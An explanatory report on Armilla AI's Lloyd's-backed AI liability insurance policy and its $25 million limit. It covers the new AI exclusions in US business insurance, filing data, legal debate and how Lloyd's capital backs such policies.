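# Armilla AI's $25 million Lloyd's-backed AI liability policy

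## What Armilla announced, and the insurance terms needed to follow it

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that designs and sells insurance for businesses whose AI systems might cause losses to others. Its main product is a liability policy, which pays what the insured business owes to others and usually the cost of defending the claim. On 21 January 2026, Armilla AI (2026) announced that this policy could now pay up to $25 million per organization. The company also widened the cover for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and for autonomous agents (systems that carry out tasks, such as placing an order, without a person approving each step). The policy is stand-alone, meaning that a business buys it as a separate contract rather than as an addition to its existing insurance.

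The first version of the policy, from April 2025, focused on losses caused by AI that performs worse than it should. The January 2026 version adds the kinds of harm that a general liability policy, the standard business policy for injury and damage, usually covers. It also lists breaches of AI regulations and leaks of private data that involve no break-in. Armilla calls it an "all-risks" policy, which in insurance normally means that it covers everything it does not exclude. Its value therefore depends on the exclusions, but Armilla does not publish the policy wording.

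Armilla aims the policy at both firms that build AI products and firms that use them. In mid-2025 it was targeting small and mid-sized businesses, including those at the larger end of the mid-market, according to *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025). By January 2026 it said it also served large technology platforms and Fortune 1000 companies, for which a higher limit makes more sense. The January release listed healthcare as a priority sector, along with finance, human resources, telecommunications, retail and others. Armilla AI's current product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, does not include healthcare in its list of sectors, though that alone does not show that Armilla refuses to insure hospitals.

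Armilla said it expanded because traditional insurers increasingly exclude or restrict AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers independent support, starting from a news report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. But insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. Researchers at RAND, another US research institute, read insurers' regulatory filings in 2026 and found that most of the market had taken no position on AI, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026). Armilla's own "about" page is closer to this finding than Armilla's press release is, because it describes most traditional policies as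 silent on AI failures, with "some insurers" adding exclusions.

### The limit and the funding

The $25 million is an aggregate limit, the most a policy pays for all claims in one policy period. Armilla offers each insured organization a limit of "up to" $25 million, so a given customer may have bought much less. A separate cap applies to losses from any single AI model.

Some websites have mistakenly reported the $25 million as money that Armilla raised from investors. FinTech Global's *Armilla AI raises $25m to expand AI liability coverage* (2026) reports that the company raised $25 million and plans to spend it on selling the policy more widely. The article cites FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026), which carries Armilla's release and concerns only policy limits. The mistake probably came from the word "raises" in that headline.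 NeuronFeed's *What Armilla AI Does* repeats the mistake, listing a "$25M round" in January 2026.

Investors had put in far less at the last public count. *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, reported a seed round (an early sale of shares) of US$4.5 million, or C$6 million. The round closed in December 2023 and brought the total raised to US$7 million. The law firm Torys puts the round at C$4.5 million in *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*. The announcement by Armilla AI (2024) uses only a dollar sign under a Toronto dateline, which may explain the disagreement. BetaKit gives the sum in both currencies, so it is more likely to be right. Every investor now listed on Armilla's "about" page was already in that seed round, so the page shows no sign of a larger round since.

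Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that designs, prices and sells policies for insurers that carry the risk. It therefore does not need to hold the money for a $25 million payout, and $7 million would cover less than a third of one. Chaucer, one of the insurers, also bought shares in the seed round, so it owns part of the firm that prices the risk it carries.

### From testing models to insuring them

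Armilla started in Toronto in 2020 as a testing business. According to Armilla AI's *About Armilla*, its staff carried out over 500 checks of how accurate, robust and fair other companies' AI systems were. A first, smaller investment round in 2021 paid for engineers to turn that work into a product. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known deep learning researchers, was among the investors.

In 2023 the company joined Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme for new insurance ideas at Lloyd's of London. During the programme it designed two products, a warranty and a liability policy. Lloyd's is a marketplace, not a single insurer. Its policies come from syndicates, which are pools of capital that accept insurance risk for their members. An earlier version of the Lloyd's page on Armilla describes the company as an AI evaluation firm that hoped to become an MGA.

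Armilla introduced its warranty in late 2023, according to Reuters' *Affirmative AI insurers expand their offerings* (2025). If an AI product that Armilla had tested did not perform as promised, the business that bought it got its licence fee back, and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) backed the promise. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told BetaKit in February 2024 that the warranty would have covered Air Canada, which had just had to honour a refund that its chatbot invented. That overstates the warranty as BetaKit describes it, because a returned licence fee would have compensated Air Canada for a faulty chatbot but would not have paid the passenger's claim itself. Liability insurance pays claims from outsiders, and Armilla did not yet sell it.

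In 2024 Armilla became a coverholder, a firm that Lloyd's syndicates have authorized to issue policies on their behalf. Insurance Journal reported that Chaucer sponsored its application. Armilla launched its liability policy on 30 April 2025 for US customers, with worldwide cover. The increase followed in January 2026.

Nobody outside Armilla AI and its insurers can say how large the increase was. In its launch release, *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* (2025), the company promised "high aggregate limits" but gave no dollar figure. Neither Insurance Journal nor the Financial Times article that Armilla reposted as *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) gave one. The January 2026 release gives the new limit but not the old one.

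Armilla's claims to be the first or only company of its kind need some care. It calls itself the first Lloyd's coverholder dedicated exclusively to AI liability. *Armilla AI*, an entry on Lloyd's page for graduates of the programme, has a similar line, but it also includes the phrase "our deep technical expertise", so Armilla probably supplied the text. In April 2025 the company also called itself the world's only MGA focused exclusively on AI insurance. Whether or not that was true then, Armilla now has competitors. Atrium, an insurer at Lloyd's, backs a coverholder named Testudo that sells generative AI liability insurance. In November 2026 the insurance firm Cowbell announced a standalone policy for US businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

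Armilla's third claim, in *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, is that its April 2025 policy was the first affirmative AI liability policy, meaning the first to explicitly cover AI failures. The German reinsurer Munich Re underwrote a performance guarantee for a fraud-detection model in 2018, and the insurer AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policy in October 2024. Neither was a standalone liability policy, so Armilla's may have been the first of that kind, but it was not the first AI insurance.

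### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a shop's customer-service chatbot tells buyers they have a year to return goods for a full refund, when the shop allows only thirty days. (Armilla uses a very similar case to illustrate its policy.) Customers who relied on the promise bring a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of the whole group. The shop spends $150,000 on lawyers, then settles for $600,000. Its liability policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million aggregate limit.

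The deductible is the part of a loss that the insured pays before the insurer pays anything. Of the $750,000 total cost, the shop pays the first $50,000 and the insurer pays $700,000, which leaves $300,000 of the limit. Suppose the chatbot invents another offer later in the same policy period, at a cost of $500,000. The insurer's share after the deductible would be $450,000, but it pays only the remaining $300,000, and the shop pays the other $200,000. The policy doesn't cover the shop's own losses, such as the cost of repairing the chatbot or sales lost while it is offline, because liability insurance covers what the shop owes to other people.

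The calculation assumes that the deductible applies to each claim and that lawyers' fees reduce the limit. Some liability policies work that way, while others pay for the defence on top of the limit. The difference can be worth millions in a large class action, and a buyer of Armilla's policy would have to check the wording to see which applies.

Whether the insurer pays at all depends first on how the policy treats AI. An exclusion is a term that removes a kind of loss from cover. If the shop's insurer has added one for generative AI, the shop will probably have to pay the refunds itself. Affirmative cover means the policy names AI failures as something it pays for. "Silent AI" refers to losses that an older policy neither names nor excludes, because the insurer wasn't thinking about chatbots when it wrote the policy.

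A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. CSIS describes a general agreement that today's broad business policies do cover AI, and Ramakrishnan himself told The Insurer, a trade publication, that existing technology policies "silently" cover it. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, from the large insurer Chubb, argues that AI makes familiar insured losses worse and should not be treated as a separate niche. But the shop may not learn how its insurer reads the old wording until after the customers have sued. Even an insurer that accepts the claim may pay little if the policy contains a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. Preet Gill of the insurance broker Lockton gave the Financial Times the example of a $5 million policy with a $25,000 sublimit for AI.

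### The policies a business may already have

Arguments over AI losses often involve four older types of policy. General liability insurance covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation. Cyber insurance mainly covers the costs of data breaches and attacks on computer systems. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers clients' financial losses when a technology product or service fails. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it.

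A loss caused by AI can fall under any of the four types of policy. If a warehouse robot injures a visitor, the claim would likely fall under general liability. Chubb still treats a chatbot's leak of customers' personal details as a cyber matter. The law firm Fenwick notes that tech E&O could traditionally cover losses from faulty software, whether or not it involved AI. Shareholders who accuse directors of misleading them about the company's AI would be making a D&O claim.

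The shop's refunds don't fit any of these policies well. Nobody was injured and nothing broke, so general liability is a poor match. No intruder entered the shop's systems, and the customers are suing the shop, not its directors. Lockton (2026), a report published with Armilla, examines almost the same problem, in which a chatbot makes false warranty promises without a breach or malicious act. It concludes that such a loss can fall outside the usual cyber and liability triggers. Both firms have a commercial interest in that conclusion, since Lockton offers Armilla's policy to its clients. Chubb's guide is more optimistic and treats a model's wrong advice as a possible E&O loss. That helps only a business that has E&O insurance, and a shoe shop may never have thought it needed any.

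## How ordinary business policies came to exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording on which most US insurers base their general liability policies. Hinton cites a RAND estimate that more than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, so a new ISO exclusion can affect many businesses. In July 2025 ISO published exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. Insurers had asked for a way to handle the new risk, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", an association of US insurance agents.

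Each of these forms is an exclusion endorsement, an optional page that an insurer can add to a policy. The insurer generally files the form with the regulator in each state where it holds a licence, then decides which customers' policies to attach it to, so it can file an exclusion and never use it. This matters for Armilla's claim that traditional insurers are retreating from AI, because most of the evidence for it is filings.

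### The three ISO forms

| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

In a general liability policy, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. CG 40 47 removes generative AI claims from both. CG 40 48 removes them only from Coverage B, so it suits an insurer that is worried about defamation claims but willing to keep covering bodily injury and property damage. CG 35 08 removes them from a separate policy that covers harm caused by a company's products or finished work, such as a staircase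 that collapses after the builder has left.

A lawsuit against Google illustrates the kind of claim that CG 40 48 would exclude. The activist Robby Starbuck sued over false statements by the company's AI, and in July 2026 Google failed to get out of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A shop whose chatbot defamed a competitor would normally rely on Coverage B in such a suit. If its policy carried CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the insurer could refuse to pay even for the shop's legal defense.

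All three forms use the same definition, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025), an insurance trade site, reprints in full. It covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". It lists code, text, images, audio and video as examples but is not limited to them. Verisk based the definition on definitions from government sources and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which state insurance regulators coordinate.

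Chatbots and image generators clearly fit this definition. The word "responses" makes other systems harder to classify. A model that scores the risk of a loan application creates no content in the everyday sense, but an insurer could argue that the score is a response. US courts usually read an unclear exclusion in the policyholder's favour, so the insurer might well lose that argument. The definition also doesn't distinguish between AI a company built and AI it rents from a supplier.

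The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects insurers and their customers to dispute how far the new exclusions reach. Many US courts read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only that a cause contributed to the harm. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a warning from Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, about a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision on a job. Suppose the decision was the spacing of the brackets under a balcony, and two years later the balcony falls and injures a tenant. If the spacing contributed to the fall, the insurer could cite CG 40 47 and refuse the whole claim, because the form has no rule for dividing a loss between AI and other causes.

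The builder could reply that the real cause was a failure to check the drawing or a badly fixed bolt, and the insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applies. Both sides may find their case hard to prove. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, has said that companies embed AI so deeply in their work that it is harder than people think to tell whether it caused a loss. The builder could also lose business before any accident happens. *What construction companies should know*, by the large insurance broker Gallagher, warns that the exclusion may affect whether a contractor meets the terms of its contracts or qualifies to bid for new ones.

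The ISO forms make no difference to the shop whose chatbot promised refunds, because general liability insurance was already poorly suited to that claim. The wording of errors and omissions policies matters more for purely financial losses, and at least one insurer has written a much broader AI exclusion for those policies.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an AI exclusion it calls "absolute". Berkley intends it for directors and officers (D&O), errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. (Fiduciary liability insurance covers claims against the people who manage employee benefit plans.) The exclusion removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, no matter who used it. A consulting firm could lose cover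 for a faulty report if a subcontractor drafted part of it with a chatbot.

Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than ISO's. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes it as including any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the listed outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions. The exclusion therefore covers systems that don't generate text or images, such as a bank's credit-scoring model or a hospital's tool for predicting which patients will get worse.

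The exclusion also applies to how a company manages and describes AI, including its internal policies, staff training, dealings with suppliers, public statements about AI and compliance with AI regulation. Hinton points out that an executive who exaggerated the company's AI abilities or disclosed too little about its use of AI would lose cover for the resulting shareholder lawsuit. D&O insurance exists largely to pay for such disputes, so the exclusion could remove important protection even if the company's AI worked perfectly.

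The magazine Rough Notes lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE alongside Berkley as insurers that have developed wording to restrict AI claims. Yet Chubb argues in its own customer guide against treating AI as a separate kind of risk. The two positions are compatible if Chubb restricts AI in some policies and accepts it in others. Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover less visibly, by revising their basic wording or narrowing a definition, changes that would not show up in a count of AI exclusions.

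None of these sources gives the number of policies with Berkley's exclusion. Insurance Journal could not reach the company for comment for its 2026 article *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

### How many insurers have filed exclusions, and how many use them

The most detailed count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, which searched state filing systems up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. New filings peaked at 413 in February 2026, according to Rosanes.

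Those figures count state-level records. An insurer that files one form in forty states probably creates forty records, so 4,078 records could come from a fairly small number of companies. "In force" means that the insurer may use the form in that state, and the figures don't show how many policies include it. They also leave out most surplus lines insurance, which specially licensed brokers sell on behalf of insurers not licensed in the buyer's state. Surplus lines insurers generally don't have to file their wording, and some were already using AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect. The count may therefore overstate the change in ordinary policies and miss much of the change in surplus lines.

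Other data suggest that a few large insurers account for many of the filings. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, a small minority of the US market by number. Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, examined more than 40,000 forms filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Seven insurers accounted for over 60 percent of the generative AI exclusions, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, another Big "I" article. Liberty Mutual and AXA accounted for almost 28 percent, and Travelers, CNA, Great American and Berkshire Hathaway were also among the leading filers.

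About 40 percent of the exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which start to pay when a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath them. A company might keep AI cover in its first $1 million of general liability insurance but lose it in the $10 million above that. The gap would appear only in a claim above $1 million. Insuraviews' presenters expect insurers to add exclusions to the underlying policies later.

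Insuraviews found that regulators had approved over 41 percent of the filings and rejected less than 1 percent. The Information reported an approval rate of more than 80 percent, which CSIS repeats, but the two figures may measure different things. The Information counted requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, while more than half of the filings in the Insuraviews count were neither approved nor rejected, probably because many were still waiting for a decision. Regulators' reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad wording, a poor or missing definition of generative AI, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

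An insurer may file an exclusion form that it doesn't plan to use immediately. Big "I" describes such a filing as a "back-pocket tool". In some states an insurer can start using a form if the regulator raises no objection within a set time, so filing early lets it complete the waiting period before it needs the form. It may also want the exclusion only for customers that use AI in risky ways, or want the form ready in case claims rise.

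RAND's researchers acknowledge that they have no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know either. He said he saw strong interest, but that any new ISO form tends to attract interest. Gallagher's guide for construction companies describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear on policies, but does not include a count.

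Confident statements about adoption have mostly come from people with something to sell. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Armilla's competitor Testudo, predicted before the forms took effect that 95 percent of insurers would "immediately" use them. Nothing published since comes close to confirming that. Interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Kenneally says that most companies have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. She also cautions that a filed exclusion may not be in use, which undercuts that claim.

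Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who works on insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions quickly in most types of policy. But she says that nearly every business now uses AI, so an insurer with a sweeping exclusion may lose customers to one without it. She adds that some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge more. CSIS describes a small specialty market that has begun to do this, including CFC, which added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

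Armilla's claim of a retreat is therefore right about insurers' preparations, which are extensive, but there is much less evidence about what insurers have done to customers' policies. The claim was even harder to support when Armilla made it in January 2026, the month the ISO forms took effect.

### RAND's three groups of insurers

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* on 16 September 2026. They read documents insurers submitted through SERFF, the electronic system most states use for insurance filings, and examined databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state AI laws. They used this material to divide insurers into three groups, which Hinton describes in detail.

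Some insurers exclude AI losses, using ISO's forms or, like Berkley, their own wording. A second group explicitly covers at least some of these losses, and it includes specialists such as Armilla and large insurers that have added AI coverage to existing products. The largest group has policies that don't mention AI. An insurer can belong to more than one group. For example, it may exclude AI from its D&O policies and leave its general liability policies unchanged.

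Romanosky and Robinson could identify the excluding insurers directly from their filings, but they counted an insurer as silent if they found no stated position. Since surplus lines policies mostly stay out of the filing system, an insurer that excludes AI only in those policies could look silent. The same gap affects the covering group. RAND found no standalone AI policy in the filings of licensed insurers, even though Armilla and others were already selling such policies elsewhere.

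Even so, RAND's finding is the strongest evidence against a general withdrawal from covering AI in ordinary policies. If most insurers had decided to stop, the filings should show more requests for permission to do so. Gallagher also says that most policies do not mention AI losses.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for AI losses, but RAND's researchers point out that the silence makes a dispute more likely. Insurers may also owe money for losses they didn't price in. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that this exposure is concentrated in cyber, D&O, general liability and technology errors and omissions policies. The finding comes from a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and so gains if insurers worry about this exposure.

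### No leading court ruling so far

No court had issued a leading decision on the new exclusions by July 2026, according to McMullin. In December, Lyons said disputes over their scope were still to come. McMullin expects the earliest cases to involve D&O and errors and omissions policies, because many AI lawsuits so far have concerned what companies told their shareholders or how they managed the technology. Berkley wrote its exclusion for those policies.

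A company whose policy is silent on AI can still be denied cover, because a claim must satisfy all the policy's other terms. A Delaware court, for example, decided that Meta's insurers did not have to pay its defence costs. *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026) links the result to lawsuits that blame harm on the way a company designed its product, and reports that this legal theory is spreading to other companies. The court did not interpret an AI exclusion or decide how far "arising out of" extends.

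### The precedent of silent cyber

Insurers faced a similar problem in the 2000s and 2010s, when businesses began to suffer hacking and data losses while holding property and liability policies that did not mention such losses. Insurers had not planned to cover these losses or charged premiums for them, but often had not excluded them either. They called this problem "silent cyber".

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disabled their computers. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, because Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion, an old term written with armed conflict in mind, did not apply. An insurer that wants to avoid paying AI claims therefore has a reason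 to write a specific exclusion before they arrive.

Lloyd's responded in July 2019 by telling all insurers in its market to make clear in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The requirement applied to property damage policies from January 2020 and to other types in stages through 2021. Insurers did not have to offer cyber cover, and many excluded it, but customers could at least see the gap and buy a separate cyber policy.

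US insurers face no comparable demand to choose a position on AI. ISO's forms are optional, and state regulators decide whether an insurer may use an exclusion but don't require insurers that are silent on AI to state a position. This helps explain how RAND's silent group can remain the largest while thousands of exclusion records accumulate. Two shops with the same chatbot could therefore have different protection because their insurers made different choices at renewal.

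When ISO added cyber exclusions to general liability policies, businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance, as Rosanes notes, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI product for contractors from licensed insurers. A contractor who loses AI cover may have to seek it in the surplus lines market, where policies are usually not protected by the state guarantee funds that pay claims when a licensed insurer fails.

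### The case that existing insurance is enough

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that insurers will add more explicit cover as demand grows. Their precedent is cyber insurance, which also started with small amounts of specialized cover. They put the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion today.

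Abraham and Sharkey also object to treating AI liability as one problem. A delivery robot that breaks someone's leg and a chatbot that defames a lawyer lead to different kinds of legal claim, and insurers have long experience of both injury and defamation. Abraham and Sharkey want courts and insurers to consider each category separately, so that trouble insuring one kind of AI harm would not count as evidence that the others are uninsurable. They also want courts deciding AI cases to expect the insurance market to develop.

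Supporters of the new exclusions have, perhaps unintentionally, provided evidence for the first part of this argument. PropertyCasualty360 presents the ISO forms as clarifying that general liability policies were never written with generative AI in mind, but it acknowledges that adding one of these forms will generally reduce cover, because the older wording did not specifically exclude AI. An exclusion can only reduce cover that already existed. A customer with an older policy could argue this in court, though the insurer would reply that it added the exclusion only to remove doubt.

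In a Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses, according to Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026). These figures are self-reported, and respondents may have defined AI losses differently. Still, full payment in about half of cases suggests that ordinary insurance has not stopped covering AI losses, although many businesses had to pay some or all of the cost themselves.

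The exclusions are a serious problem for the optimistic view in the short term. An insurer can end silent cover by changing its wording at renewal, which comes every year for most business policies. CG 40 47 also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, the categories where Abraham and Sharkey's case for relying on familiar insurance looks strongest. A business whose robot injures someone could lose its cover for the claim if the robot runs on a model that falls within ISO's definition.

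The cyber precedent is also less reassuring for a business that needs insurance now. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, and companies are adopting AI much faster. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about the eventual size of the market, many businesses could spend years with partial cover or none. Kenneally found that insurers were adding exclusions to their policies faster than they were expanding explicit AI cover.

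In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that liability rules should take account of what insurance against the resulting claims would cost. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. If that rule makes insurance much more expensive, he argues, it could hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Abraham and Sharkey expect insurers to meet the need for AI cover, but Geistfeld's argument implies that the price may depend heavily on which rules the courts choose.

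Abraham and Sharkey predict the growth of specialist policies such as Armilla's, so their argument leaves room for its product. But it weakens the case for buying one if a business's existing policies don't mention AI, because the business may be paying twice for some of the same protection. A business whose general liability policy now carries CG 40 47 has a stronger reason to buy. Customers can check their renewal documents for ISO's form numbers, but they also need to read the definitions and any wording the insurer wrote itself.

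## Who carries the risk, and what the $25 million limit means

A business must buy Armilla's policy through an insurance broker, who describes the business and its AI systems to Armilla. If Armilla agrees to insure them, it sets a price and issues the policy through a company called Armilla Insurance Services. The insurers behind the policy are responsible for paying claims, and each normally owes only its own share.

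### Armilla's authority to issue policies

A company called a managing agent runs each syndicate at Lloyd's. It can let an outside firm, called a coverholder, accept risks for the syndicate under a contract called a binding authority. According to Lloyd's *Coverholders* page, the contract can allow the coverholder to choose which risks to accept, issue policies and manage claims. In another guide, Lloyd's says coverholders normally collect premiums too, but only that they "may be allowed" to handle claims. Armilla's binding authority isn't public, so a buyer would need to ask who would decide its claim and how large a policy Armilla can issue without the insurers' approval.

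Armilla works for the insurers. HMRC's *LLM1100*, a page from the UK tax authority's manual on Lloyd's, describes a coverholder as the agent of the managing agent, not of the policyholder. The broker normally represents the buyer but also earns money from the sale. Armilla advertises "competitive commissions" to brokers in *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI*.

To become a coverholder, a firm needs a Lloyd's broker and a managing agent to sponsor it, and it must give Lloyd's its business plans and financial information. These requirements offer buyers some reassurance about how the firm is run. Lloyd's counted 3,464 approved coverholders at the end of 2022, so the status is not rare. The application steps that Lloyd's describes do not test whether a firm's technical methods work, for example whether Armilla's checks of AI models predict which customers will suffer losses.

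Binding authorities usually run for about a year. If the insurers declined to renew Armilla's, they would still owe claims under the policies it had already issued, but Armilla would need new insurers before it could sell more. A business that has promised its customers to keep AI insurance for several years therefore depends on both Armilla and the insurers continuing to offer it.

### The insurers and their shares

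Chaucer led the binding authority when the policy launched in April 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Armilla AI now says the policy is backed by Lloyd's underwriters "including" Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex, so there may be others.

All three are established commercial insurers. Chaucer belongs to China Re, a large Chinese reinsurer, and AXIS is a specialty insurer based in Bermuda. Convex collected $5.9 billion in premiums in 2025 and launched its own Lloyd's syndicate that year, as Gallin (2026) reports in *Convex delivers strong underwriting performance in 2025 as GWP nears $6bn*. The US insurer AIG bought about 35 percent of Convex in February 2026, and the investment firm Onex holds the controlling share. Rough Notes lists AIG among the insurers that have developed wording to restrict AI claims, but AIG now has a large stake in a company that helps insure the same kind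 of risk.

Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* names Swiss Re and the reinsurer Greenlight Re only as backers of Armilla's separate performance warranty, which Chaucer also backs. Armilla's page for brokers lists Greenlight Re beside the three insurers, probably because the page advertises both products, so readers could mistake Greenlight Re for a backer of the liability policy.

Insurers at Lloyd's commonly share large or complex risks. Insurance Journal's *Syndicates* (2010) describes how a lead underwriter takes part of a risk and other syndicates take percentages of the rest. Neither Armilla nor its insurers have published how the insurers split this policy. Suppose, for illustration, that Chaucer has 50 percent, AXIS 30 percent and Convex 20 percent. If a shop's chatbot causes a loss for which the policy pays $5 million, Chaucer owes $2.5 million, AXIS $1.5 million and Convex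 $1 million.

If Convex could not pay its $1 million, Chaucer and AXIS would not have to make up the difference. A standard clause for shared policies, reproduced in Premier Group's *Several Liabilities Clause*, makes the insurers' obligations "several and not joint", so each is liable only for its own percentage. Armilla's policy probably contains this clause or a similar one. The same principle applies inside a syndicate, where members, which may be companies or individuals, bear losses in proportion to the capital they contributed, according to HMRC's *LLM1080*.

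When two or more syndicates underwrite a policy, Lloyd's rules generally have a lead insurer handle the claim for the others, so the shop usually wouldn't have to argue its case separately with each syndicate. If Chaucer, which led the launch, also leads the claims, its reading of the policy could matter most to the shop.

The insurers may buy reinsurance. Each syndicate arranges its own, as Lloyd's explains in *Understanding our marketplace*. None of Armilla's insurers has said who reinsures the AI liability policy or how much of the risk they pass on. The buyer's contract is with the insurers, so the insurers would still owe the claim if a reinsurer failed to pay.

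### What "Lloyd's-backed" promises

According to the disclaimer on Armilla's website, "certain underwriters at Lloyd's" underwrite the policy. Lloyd's runs the market where they operate and holds a fund that can help if one of them fails. Armilla is less precise in *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*, where it tells potential partners that their clients can get a policy "backed by Lloyd's of London and A-rated carriers". That phrase could suggest that Lloyd's itself is one of the insurers.

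Lloyd's *Capital structure* page describes three layers of money that support a Lloyd's policy. Syndicates first pay claims from the premiums and other assets they hold in trust, which totalled £95.3 billion across the market at the end of 2025. The second layer is the £31.1 billion that members have deposited at Lloyd's. To set these deposits, each managing agent estimates the capital its syndicate would need to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes, and Lloyd's adds 35 percent. One member's deposit cannot be used to pay another member's losses.

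The third layer includes the Central Fund, which held £3.2 billion at the end of 2025. Lloyd's could call on members for another £3 billion. Unlike the deposits, the fund can pay for any member that runs out of money. In the illustration, it could cover the $1 million that Convex failed to pay. But the Council of Lloyd's, which governs the market, decides whether to use the fund, so the shop has no automatic right to the money. In a letter on whether Lloyd's underwriters may insure pension plans against fraud, the U.S. Department of Labor (2024) describes the fund as backing every policy that Lloyd's syndicates write, subject to the Council's approval and confirmation that the claim is valid.

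The Council would have a strong reason to approve a valid claim, because a refusal would damage confidence in every other Lloyd's policy. The insurers are also large enough that a single AI claim should not trouble them. A full $25 million payout would equal about 0.4 percent of Convex's premiums for 2025, and Convex would owe only part of it. A buyer therefore has more reason to worry that the insurers will dispute a claim than that they will be unable to pay it. None of the three layers helps a business whose claim falls outside the policy. (Simultaneous failures at many customers could cost the insurers far more, a problem that a later section examines.)

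Lloyd's also keeps money in the United States for American customers. The Labor Department's letter describes a $100 million trust deposit for all US holders of Lloyd's surplus lines policies. *Surplus Lines* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), puts US surplus lines premiums at $131 billion in 2024 and the share of Lloyd's syndicates at 16 percent, or about $21 billion. The deposit equals less than half of one percent of Lloyd's share of premiums. Lloyd's *United States trust deeds* page describes separate trust funds that also hold security for these customers.

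### Why the policy is sold as surplus lines insurance

Armilla sells its policy in the United States as surplus lines insurance. Surplus lines insurers "are subject to significantly less regulation" than those licensed in the buyer's state, according to NAIC's *State Licensing Handbook* (2025). New York passed the first surplus lines law in 1890 and extended it four years later so that Lloyd's could write fire insurance there. Lloyd's underwriters can now legally sell surplus lines policies in every state.

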